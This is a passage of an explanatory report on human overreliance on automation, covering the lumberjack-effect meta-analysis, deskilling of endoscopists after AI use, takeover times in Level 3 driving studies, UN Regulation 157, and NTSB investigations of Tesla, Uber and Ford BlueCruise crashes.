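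*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts this calculation for a flight simulation with one automated task. The model rates the efficiency of each way of dividing attention, and the most efficient one was the same however reliable the automation was. When the model was applied to data from an earlier experiment, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, which seems to support the claim that they were complacent. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and it should have become less efficient if growing trust had been making them careless.

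One reply to Moray and Inagaki is that Parasuraman and colleagues' other participants caught more failures while doing the same three tasks, so better monitoring was possible. This reply holds only if those participants did not steer or manage fuel worse as a result. Whether operators monitored poorly or divided their attention well and still missed failures may matter less to a plant's owner than to a psychologist. If operators miss failures even when they divide their attention as well as anyone could, telling them to be more careful will not help, and the plant needs another safeguard.

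### The out-of-the-loop problem

An operator can also look at a display often enough but absorb little of what it shows. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied people making navigation decisions with an expert system's help. They varied how much control participants kept over the decisions, then made the system fail so that participants had to decide without it. Participants with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and how much awareness they lost depended largely on how much control they had kept.

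Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a change from active to passive processing. A person choosing a route has to compare the options and predict the result of each. Someone watching a program choose can see the same information without doing that work. If this explanation is right, telling operators to look at the screen more often would not fully solve the problem, because they would still be looking passively.

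It also suggests that keeping people involved in part of a task should help them recover when the automation fails. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a later study of a dynamic control task, compared several ways of dividing the work between people and the machine. People benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but only during normal operation. After a failure, people recovered less well if the machine had been carrying out the actions for them.

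### Better routine work, worse recovery

This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation is supposed to improve performance and reduce workload while it works, but leave operators worse off when it fails. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis in which they and others tested this prediction on 18 studies.

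Each study compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree is higher if the machine does more of the work at a given stage, or if it helps at later stages. In a hospital, for instance, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms at the first stage, then combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and finally deliver the drug through an automatic pump. The meta-analysis ranked the versions in each study by degree of automation and by how well people did with them. It then calculated a correlation that is 1 if the two rankings match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

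| Measure | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, although results varied between studies. Of the nine studies that measured performance after a breakdown, five found that performance got worse with more automation. Of the 11 that measured situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The correlations also don't measure how much worse operators became. The method treated any statistically significant difference between two versions as a difference in rank, so a delay of one second could count as much as a delay of a minute.

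The effect looked strongest where researchers compared automation that analyses information with automation that also chooses what to do. In the six studies that made this comparison, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since an operator who still has to choose an action has to think about the situation. But only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, so the correlation is weak support for a general rule about design.

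### Professionals in a nuclear control room

Most participants in these studies were students who had learned an unfamiliar task a few hours earlier. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators of nuclear power plants, doubt that the results apply to professionals. They pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 studies had used anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise.

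In the four studies, a higher degree of automation had mixed effects even when the automation was working. Airline pilots performed better, military personnel performed worse, and the other two groups showed no difference. Only the study of air traffic controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found that the degree of automation had no effect on that or any other measure. This is too little evidence to tell whether professionals are subject to the lumberjack effect.

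Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether a scale from less to more automation is useful for complicated machines. They quote a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had written policies around fixed levels of automation. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, which can't all be ranked from least to most automated. Several airlines later dropped the fixed levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

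Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported an experiment in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Contrary to the prediction, their situation awareness rose with more automation. The predicted effects on workload and on how well crews handled failures did not appear.

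Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the assistant itself breaks down or gives wrong instructions. In the experiment, crews had to handle a plant valve that would not close, while the computer guiding them through the procedures kept working. A good assistant might well help people deal with a broken valve.

They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment had only eight crews, so it could have missed a real effect on how well they handled failures. When the crews rated their own experience, they reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

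These are strong objections, especially the one about the valve. Jamieson and Skraaning nevertheless kept to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argued that researchers had defined automation failure too narrowly or too broadly, and reviewed three aviation incidents that did not fit the narrow definition. For example, a faulty sensor can feed false data to an automatic system that then does what its designers intended. A theory that covered only broken components would also explain little about the San Antonio crash, where the cruise control worked as designed.

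Neither side has shown how professionals cope when a highly automated assistant fails in realistic work. The evidence best supports a narrower trade-off than the one usually stated, in which people who have recently learned a task tend to recover worse from a machine's failure when the machine was doing more of the task for them.

### What doctors found without the AI

Laboratory experiments lasting a few hours can't show much about the loss of skills that took years to learn. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues followed experienced doctors over several months at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marks suspected polyps on the video while the doctor moves a camera through the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a common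 measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

After the centres introduced AI, they used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations without AI before and after the doctors had become used to it. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 examinations without AI (22.4%) in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

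Loss of skill is one possible explanation, but the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but the patients before and after were different people and may have differed in other ways. The centres also became busier, with 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI. Tired or hurried doctors would find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

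Another reason for caution is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was also below the 28.4% they had achieved before the software was introduced. If they had only become worse at working unaided, one would expect the software to make up for more of the loss. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could have lowered detection rates both with and without AI.

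Even if AI use did cause the fall, the doctors may still have been able to recognise an adenoma but searched for one less actively. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over 2,000 procedures. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark something, and so searched less even on days when it was off. That would be closer to complacency, and a doctor might be able to correct it just by being aware of it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could show the doctors recorded images with adenomas already in view and ask them to identify the growths. Doctors who did this as well as before would have kept their ability to recognise adenomas.

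Bainbridge suggested that operators could keep their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by using a simulator if that was impractical. She knew of one automated plant where the operators switched to manual control on night shifts when no managers were present. She attributed this to how much skill matters to the people who have it, partly because it gives them confidence that they could take over if they had to.

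Practice of this kind maintains a skill that the operator already has. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time depended on former manual operators, whose abilities later generations would never acquire. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same concern about AI agents, whose users may hand over a kind of work before they have learned to do it. Their example of overreliance among experts is an experienced programmer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. The programmer may never have learned enough of that language to recognise the agent's mistakes.

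## Taking back control when the machine asks

Unlike the doctors in Poland, who may have got used to waiting for their software to mark something, the driver of a Level 3 car is supposed to wait, and may read emails until the car issues a takeover request. A chime tells the driver when to act, which should make taking over easier than noticing a failure unaided. But a driver who has been reading knows little about the surrounding traffic when the chime sounds, and may have only seconds to find out. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments, most of them since 2015, to measure how quickly drivers take over and how well they then drive.

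### How a takeover experiment works

In a typical study, *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees, one at a time, in a full-sized car on a moving platform with a motorway projected around it. The simulated car drove itself at up to 120 km/h and overtook slower vehicles. The researchers told participants that the system was flawless and that they need not watch the road unless it signalled them to take over. Participants did a visual task to keep their eyes busy, half of them on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console.

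After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash blocking the lane ahead. At the same moment, a tone sounded and an icon lit up. Participants could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which was empty. Eye tracking showed that four participants had been paying extra attention to the scene, so the researchers left them out of the analysis. Of the other 28, 15 had five seconds before they would reach the crash, and 13 had seven. The researchers also analysed data from 13 people who drove the same route by hand and got no warning.

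Gold and colleagues timed the takeover until the driver turned the wheel two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down, because smaller movements might not be deliberate. Several later studies used the same thresholds.

Takeover time ends with that first action, so researchers also measure takeover quality. They record collisions, how hard the driver braked or swerved, how close the car came to the obstacle, and how long its speed and lane position took to settle.

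Measures of how well a driver takes back control can conflict. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, found 38 such indicators and no agreed standard for combining them. One common indicator is the shortest time to collision during the manoeuvre. A driver can score well on it by braking abruptly, but abrupt braking scores poorly on most of the others.

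### Five seconds or seven

| Measure | Five-second budget | Seven-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First braking after the request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering after the request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

In Gold and colleagues' experiment, the drivers given five seconds acted sooner but generally drove worse. They braked more often and checked their mirrors less, and three of them stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder when they could have changed lanes. The drivers given seven seconds split the extra two seconds between deciding and carrying out the manoeuvre. According to the averages Liang and colleagues list for this experiment, these drivers first acted 0.8 seconds later, which left them 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

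With so few drivers, the comparison between five and seven seconds is unreliable, and the difference in peak acceleration between those two groups could easily be chance. The contrast with manual driving is much clearer. People who had been driving all along reacted in roughly half the time, even without an alarm, and steered or braked far more gently. Drivers who had seven seconds to take over still steered or braked more roughly than manual drivers who had five seconds to react. Only a minority in either takeover group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so the others could have hit a car in their blind spot.

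Seven seconds became a common time budget in later experiments, although Gold and colleagues had not shown that it was enough. They wrote that the effects of automation were still visible at seven seconds.

### What makes drivers faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 mean or median takeover times from 4,556 participants in 129 studies. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Designers can do little with such a wide range, so the researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which largely removes differences in equipment and participants.

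| Comparison | Change in mean takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | More than five studies |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | More than five studies |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert | +1.19 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | Five studies or fewer |
| Looking at a task that leaves the hands free | +0.29 s | More than five studies |
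| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five studies or fewer |
| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | More than five studies |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | More than five studies |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five studies or fewer |

Drivers take much longer to retake control when they are holding a device than when they are only looking at one. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers needed more time to move their arms from the other task to the controls than to perceive and understand the request. Watching a film on a fixed screen may therefore delay a driver less than holding a phone. Visual signals work poorly on their own because a driver looking elsewhere can miss them.

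Zhang and colleagues also built a statistical model that estimates each effect while holding the others constant. It predicts a mean takeover time of 2.15 seconds for a Level 3 driver who is doing a hands-free visual task, hears the request and faces an urgent hazard with no other traffic to consider. Holding a device raises this to 2.71 seconds. Having no collision ahead, or one at least 15 seconds away, raises it to 3.43 seconds. Adding a vibration to the sound lowers it to 1.80 seconds.

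They found no clear effect of age, although six studies compared groups whose average ages differed by up to about 50 years. Older people have slower reactions in simple tests, but they may take over promptly out of caution even when they don't need to hurry.

The effect of practice casts some doubt on the overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people under more than one condition, so many of the averages include drivers who had dealt with a request earlier in the experiment. Someone who has owned a car for months without getting a request is more like a participant on the first attempt, and participants take about a second longer on their first attempt than on their second.

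### Why more time makes drivers slower

Drivers given more time to take over respond later. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how quickly drivers can act from how quickly they want to. A driver with two seconds has to act at once, while one with 15 can look in the mirrors, put down the phone and adjust the seat before touching the brake, and all of this counts as takeover time. The delay usually helps, because the driver knows more about the road by the time they act.

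A more recent meta-analysis by Sekadakis and Yannis pooled 51 studies of Level 2 and 3 driving automation. According to a summary by NRSO, a road safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens, shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and swerving, more variation in lane position and a moderate increase in crashes. Urgency could explain both the quick reactions and the worse outcomes, because urgent situations make drivers react sooner and leave them less room to manoeuvre, so the finding doesn't show that reacting quickly causes crashes.

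The two meta-analyses disagree about the effects of traffic and time budget. Sekadakis and Yannis found that takeovers were faster in heavier traffic, perhaps because drivers were more alert, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that traffic slowed takeovers. Sekadakis and Yannis also found a much weaker effect of time budget than Zhang and colleagues did; takeover time rose by only 1.8% for each extra second. The effect may fade as budgets get longer. In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, mean takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a three-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an 11-second budget, then fell to 3.08 seconds with a 15-second budget.

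Zhang and colleagues concluded that a low average takeover time should not necessarily be a design goal. They recommended giving drivers more time, for instance with sensors that detect hazards from farther away. Judged only by takeover time, an alarm that startles drivers into acting half a second sooner would look like an improvement even if it made them swerve.

### The slowest drivers

Most drivers take back control within a few seconds, but a small number take much longer, so an average takeover time also hides the drivers most likely to crash.

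The following example is illustrative. Suppose takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. The standard deviation σ and mean μ of that bell curve are

σ = √ln(1 + (1.5/3)²) ≈ 0.472

μ = ln 3 − σ²/2 ≈ 0.987

The logarithm of 5 is 1.609, which is 1.32 standard deviations above μ. On a bell curve, about 9% of cases lie beyond that point, so about 9% of drivers need more than five seconds. The same calculation for other time budgets gives these results:

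| Time budget | Drivers who have not acted when it runs out |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds (the mean) | 41% |
| 5 seconds | 9% |
| 7 seconds | 2% |
| 10 seconds | 0.3% |

If a car allowed only the mean takeover time, four in ten drivers would respond too late. A seven-second limit also has to cover the manoeuvre itself. If changing lanes takes three seconds, drivers have to start within four, and 20% would start too late. If 10,000 cars each issued one request a week with a seven-second limit, about 200 drivers a week would not have touched the controls when time ran out.

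Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, repeat an earlier review's warning that designing for the average driver excludes a large part of the driving population. According to the same review, drivers under no time pressure take a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to take back control than drivers under pressure.

That difference is one reason not to take the percentages literally. Some people who needed six seconds in a relaxed experiment would have managed in four if they had seen a wreck ahead, so the calculation may exaggerate how many would be late. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the averages usually leave out participants who never responded. Crashes may also involve extremely rare cases, such as a sleeping driver, that an experiment with 30 alert volunteers will not capture.

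Leaving out people who run out of time also makes short budgets appear to speed drivers up. In the illustrative distribution, drivers who respond within five seconds take 2.65 seconds on average, and those who respond within seven take 2.88, so there would be a gap of about a quarter of a second even if nobody hurried. Gold and colleagues found a difference of 0.8 seconds between the two budgets, most of which probably reflects a real change in behaviour.

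### How much time is enough

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time drivers should have when asked to take back control. They divide this time budget into the time a driver needs to take over and a buffer to carry out the manoeuvre safely and comfortably. In 11 studies they list as examples, researchers tested budgets from 2 to 60 seconds and recommended between 5 and 15. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds to act, and the recommended budgets left a buffer of 6 seconds. The takeover time has received most of the attention, although the buffer was more than twice as long.

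These averages are a weak basis for a rule. In eight of the 11 studies, the recommended budget was the longest one the researchers had tried, or longer. A team that compared only four and seven seconds could not find out whether drivers needed 12.

Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly get worse. Too short a budget leads to panicked steering and collisions. With a very long one, the driver may see no reason for the request and treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues judge outcomes by comfort and efficiency as well as safety, and they expect safety to stay high after the peak while drivers become less satisfied. Some drivers may not mind a long budget, since one study found that elderly people preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues have not fitted the proposed curve to data and offer it as a starting point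 for experiments.

They favour time budgets that adapt to the driver. A car might detect a phone in the driver's hand, predict a slow takeover and issue the request earlier. This could work well for roadworks on the car's map. It can't help with an obstacle that the sensors have only just detected, because the distance and speed have already fixed the time available. The car could prepare for such obstacles only by driving more slowly whenever the driver seems likely to respond slowly.

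### From the simulator to the road

Only five of Zhang and colleagues' 129 studies used a real car, with good reason. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) note in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* that a simulator can reproduce situations too risky to test in reality. But people in a simulator know they cannot be hurt, so they may not hurry as they would on a road.

Participants in simulator studies also have reason to expect a request. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, note as a limit of the evidence that participants know they are in an experiment. Gold and colleagues' participants had practised responding to the request in an earlier drive, then got a real one within about 15 minutes. A car owner's first request may come after months of uneventful commuting, when they have half forgotten what the sound means. Expecting a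 request would make response times in simulators too short, while low perceived danger would make them too long, and nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

Data from real roads are sparse. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang and colleagues' collection. The first United Nations rules for approving Level 3 cars took effect only in 2021, so the people in these cases were probably test drivers watching the road, not owners reading emails. The shorter times therefore do not show that ordinary drivers do better on real roads. Better data may be slow to arrive because Mercedes has paused its Level 3 programme and BMW has moved to drop its own.

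The experiments are more reliable on what makes people slower to take back control than on how long they take. A handheld phone will probably delay a driver on a real motorway, as it does in a simulator, but the delay may not be 1.33 seconds.

### What a Level 3 car has to do

Regulators have not settled on a single time budget either. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep themselves in lane and control their own speed on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and that physically separate the two directions of traffic. The original version limited these cars to 60 km/h. The current series of amendments allows up to 130 km/h, but a car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safe place to stop.

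The regulation requires "sufficient time" for a safe takeover but gives no general figure. The request has to include a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration, and the car has to switch off any film or email on its own screens. Within four seconds, the warning has to become stronger and, unless the car is stationary, include a touch signal. If the driver still does not respond, the car has to begin a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It turns on the hazard lights, slows down, normally by no more than 4 m/s², and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the lane it is already in.

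For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, these rules imply a minimum time budget, because the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in the first ten seconds after the request, then needs nine more seconds and about 160 metres to stop at 4 m/s². Unless it slows down earlier, it must therefore issue the request at least 19 seconds and 520 metres ahead. At 60 km/h, the minimum is about 14 seconds. Both times are much longer than the five to eight seconds allowed in many of the experiments.

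For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings or sudden bad weather, the car has to issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. It has to keep driving while it waits, and it must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it is allowed to operate. Gold and colleagues asked drivers to avoid a wreck five seconds away, but a car approved under this regulation would have to stop for the wreck on its own, so the driver's response would matter less. In this respect the regulation is stricter than SAE International's definition of Level 3, which does not require the car to guarantee a safe stop.

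Severe failures, such as a loss of power or a fault in an essential control unit, are an exception. The car may then begin stopping immediately and may no longer be able to meet the other requirements. It only has to aim to make a safe takeover possible. A driver could still have very little time to take over and little help, so the experiments on urgent takeovers remain relevant.

The car also has to check that somebody is available to take over. It must have detected at least two kinds of sign, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it has to issue a takeover request. If a driver loses consciousness, the car may therefore have to drive safely by itself for nearly a minute before it begins to stop.

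Some of the rules address how well drivers take over. When a driver responds to a request just by taking hold of the wheel, the car may switch off its automation only after confirming that the driver is attentive, for example that he or she is looking at the road or the mirrors. This should prevent a half-awake driver from taking control by grabbing the wheel, although a firm enough turn still overrides the system. The rule depends on the camera and software judging attention correctly. In San Antonio, Ford's software classified a driver as attentive while he was looking mostly at a screen.

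These periods appear stable. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an online record of the regulation's amendments, describes four supplements to the current series and mentions no change to the warning period. The next changes, due for a vote in March 2027, concern approval across several countries and manufacturers' safety management, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026). A UN forum approved separate rules in June 2026 for cars that never rely on a driver to take over, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

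Regulation 157 also requires a car to detect every situation in which it needs to give control back to the driver. The time budget, the escalating warning and the ten-second wait all begin when the car detects such a situation. If the car misses the problem, the driver gets no request and may still be reading emails when the danger arises.

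## Failures that come without a warning

A Level 2 car isn't required to detect every problem it can't handle, so its driver has to be ready at any moment for a silent failure, one that comes without a warning. AI agents can fail silently too, for instance by writing code with a defect that no test catches.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) use the term "silent failure" more narrowly in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, applying it only to a system that is not working as intended. They call it a system limitation when a working system meets something its designers know it can't handle, such as an object lying in the lane. The distinction matters mainly before the drive, when a manufacturer can teach drivers about known limitations, because on the road the driver gets no warning in either case.

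### Noticing the hazard and doubting the machine

A driver who hears a takeover request learns that there is a problem and that the car will not deal with it. In a silent failure, the driver has to notice the hazard and also conclude that the car will not handle it. The second step can be harder, because the driver cannot see whether the car will brake until the moment when braking should begin.

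Suppose a car travelling at 70 km/h normally starts to brake 50 metres from a stationary vehicle, but this time it doesn't. A driver who never expected the car to brake starts moving a foot to the brake pedal at the 50-metre point. That takes a second, during which the car covers 19 metres. Hard braking at 8 m/s² then stops it in 24 metres, 7 metres short of the vehicle. Another driver watches the vehicle just as closely but waits for the car to brake, and needs one more second to realise that it won't. This driver starts braking 11 metres from the vehicle and hits it at about 51 km/h.

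Pipkorn and colleagues describe a simulator study in which adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, failed without warning while that vehicle braked. Drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed.

### The Volvo test-track studies

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, all from Volvo Cars, studied what drivers do when automation that has worked very reliably meets something it can't handle. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The crash figures come from the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments, which Pipkorn and colleagues later analysed in more detail.

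Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a rural test track near Gothenburg. The car seemed to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was operating it. It followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h.

Sixteen of the drivers had read instructions, and the other 60 had taken classroom training. The researchers told all of them to supervise the car continuously and gave examples of when they would have to intervene, including for objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder to watch the road. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

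After half an hour, drivers approached an object on the road, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag. They could glimpse it from the top of a rise, 11 seconds before reaching it, but the car in front then hid it again. That car suddenly changed lanes when the drivers were about 60 metres, or three seconds, from the object. The automated car did not brake or give any warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object.

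| Condition | Hit the inflatable car | Hit the garbage bag |
|---|---|---|
| Hands required on the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Hands not required on the wheel | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 |

With so few drivers, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 39%. Even 19% is high for people who had just learned that the car might not avoid an object in the lane.

All but one of the 76 drivers, including those who crashed, kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Yet about a third of those who crashed never touched the wheel, nearly half never steered, and none braked. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch, in which the driver expects the automation to act and it does not. Afterwards, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the object.

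Pipkorn and colleagues compared drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the situation. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. The two groups seem to have noticed the object at about the same time. The median high-trust driver showed surprise 7.6 seconds before reaching it, and the median low-trust driver 7.3 seconds. But high-trust drivers typically began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers. This suggests the high-trust drivers were slower to conclude that they had to act.

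Trust was only part of the explanation, since 25 high-trust drivers avoided the object. They tended to show surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, though that difference could be due to chance. An earlier analysis of the same experiments found that 70% of those who crashed had paid little attention to the road in the preceding half hour. Some of them may have been slow at both steps.

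The researchers asked about trust only after the test, so the answers may partly reflect what had just happened. Drivers who had hit an object had an obvious reason to say they were relying on the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the result as an association. Participants also knew they were in a study and could have assumed that nobody would let them get hurt. A driver might reasonably decide that a garbage bag is not worth swerving for, but that can't explain the 8 of 30 who hit the inflatable car.

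In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (2021), Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin trained 96 people to use a car with adaptive cruise control and modified steering assistance. To manipulate expectations, they made the steering assistance sound better or worse than it was to some of the participants. On public roads, people with high expectations were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, regardless of what the car could do. On a test track, each participant then faced a surprise, either the car drifting out of its lane or a slow vehicle suddenly coming into view ahead.

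The training had no effect on how quickly participants responded to the surprise, so the evidence that high expectations make drivers respond late to silent failures still rests mainly on the association found at Volvo. Several participants did not brake for the slow vehicle at all and left the braking to the cruise control. Afterwards, participants kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, but their trust ratings did not change significantly.

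### What crash investigators found

Unlike the ordinary motorists in Volvo's experiments, the person supervising an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 was a paid safety driver. The car, in automated mode, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path, so the driver got no useful warning. Federal investigators blamed the driver's distraction and also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly.

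The NTSB investigated fatal or serious crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, in Williston, Delray Beach, Mountain View and Culver City between 2016 and 2019. Each time, the agency found that the probable cause included inattention or distraction resulting from overreliance on the automation. In Mountain View, the driver was playing a game on his phone. In the other cases, investigators inferred that the drivers were disengaged because they did not respond to obvious hazards that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid.

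In the Volvo experiments, people who were looking straight at an obstacle also failed to respond, so a lack of response doesn't prove that a driver was looking elsewhere. Overreliance could explain a crash in either case, but a reminder to watch the road would help only a driver who was looking away.

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also found Autopilot's safeguards inadequate. After NHTSA investigated, Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the system's checks on drivers. By the time NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to have played a part.

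The two Ford BlueCruise crashes that the NTSB reported on in 2026 left much better records of what the drivers were doing. In San Antonio, the road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in plain view for about 12 seconds. The driver probably looked at the road for a total of one second in the last five seconds before the crash. The NTSB's report also gives a figure of 0.4 seconds, but the longer figure matches a list of three glances lasting 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The driver told police that he saw only "a black thing", so he apparently never got as far as judging whether the car would brake.

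Short glances are especially unreliable when a driver expects nothing to happen. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which people watched brief clips of road scenes. When only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the hazards, even though these were sudden and obvious. A driver on a quiet motorway at ten in the evening likewise has little reason to expect a stopped car.

The second crash happened eight days later in Philadelphia, at 3:16 in the morning. A Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise entered a work zone with a 45 mph limit and hit a stationary car at 72 mph, pushing it into another. The two men who had been driving the stopped cars died. Just before the crash, a car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped cars, and nobody knows how long it had blocked the Ford driver's view. The Ford's sensors first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact.

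According to the in-car camera system, the driver was looking at the road for all of the last five seconds before impact. But a photograph taken by the same camera two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark, rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to Newsday.

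The NTSB also attributed this crash partly to overreliance, but the evidence is weaker than in San Antonio. Investigators did not interview the driver and could not establish how well she knew BlueCruise. A drunk driver using a phone might also have crashed in a car with no automation. Her speed is easier to connect to the system's design, which let her set a cruising speed far above the limit. At 45 mph she would have had nearly eight seconds to see the stopped car, instead of about five.

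Better automatic braking could make the driver's vigilance less critical. From September 2029, a federal rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting stationary vehicles at speeds up to 62 mph, and to at least start braking at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph, roughly the speed in the San Antonio crash, would hit at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. By one estimate, the slower impact would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from 76% to less than 1%. Ford said it would seriously consider the NTSB's recommendations and pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*.

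### How a car checks the driver's attention

Car makers have two main ways of checking that a Level 2 driver is supervising. The older way uses a sensor that measures torque, the twisting force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. If the sensor detects no torque for a certain time, the car gives a warning. In BlueCruise's hands-required mode, the first warning comes after 15 seconds.

A torque sensor measures what a driver's hands are doing, but gives little indication of where the driver is looking. A driver can hold the wheel with one hand and a phone with the other, and some drivers have defeated such systems by hanging a weight on the wheel. Since 2017, the NTSB has urged car makers that relied on torque alone to find a better method.

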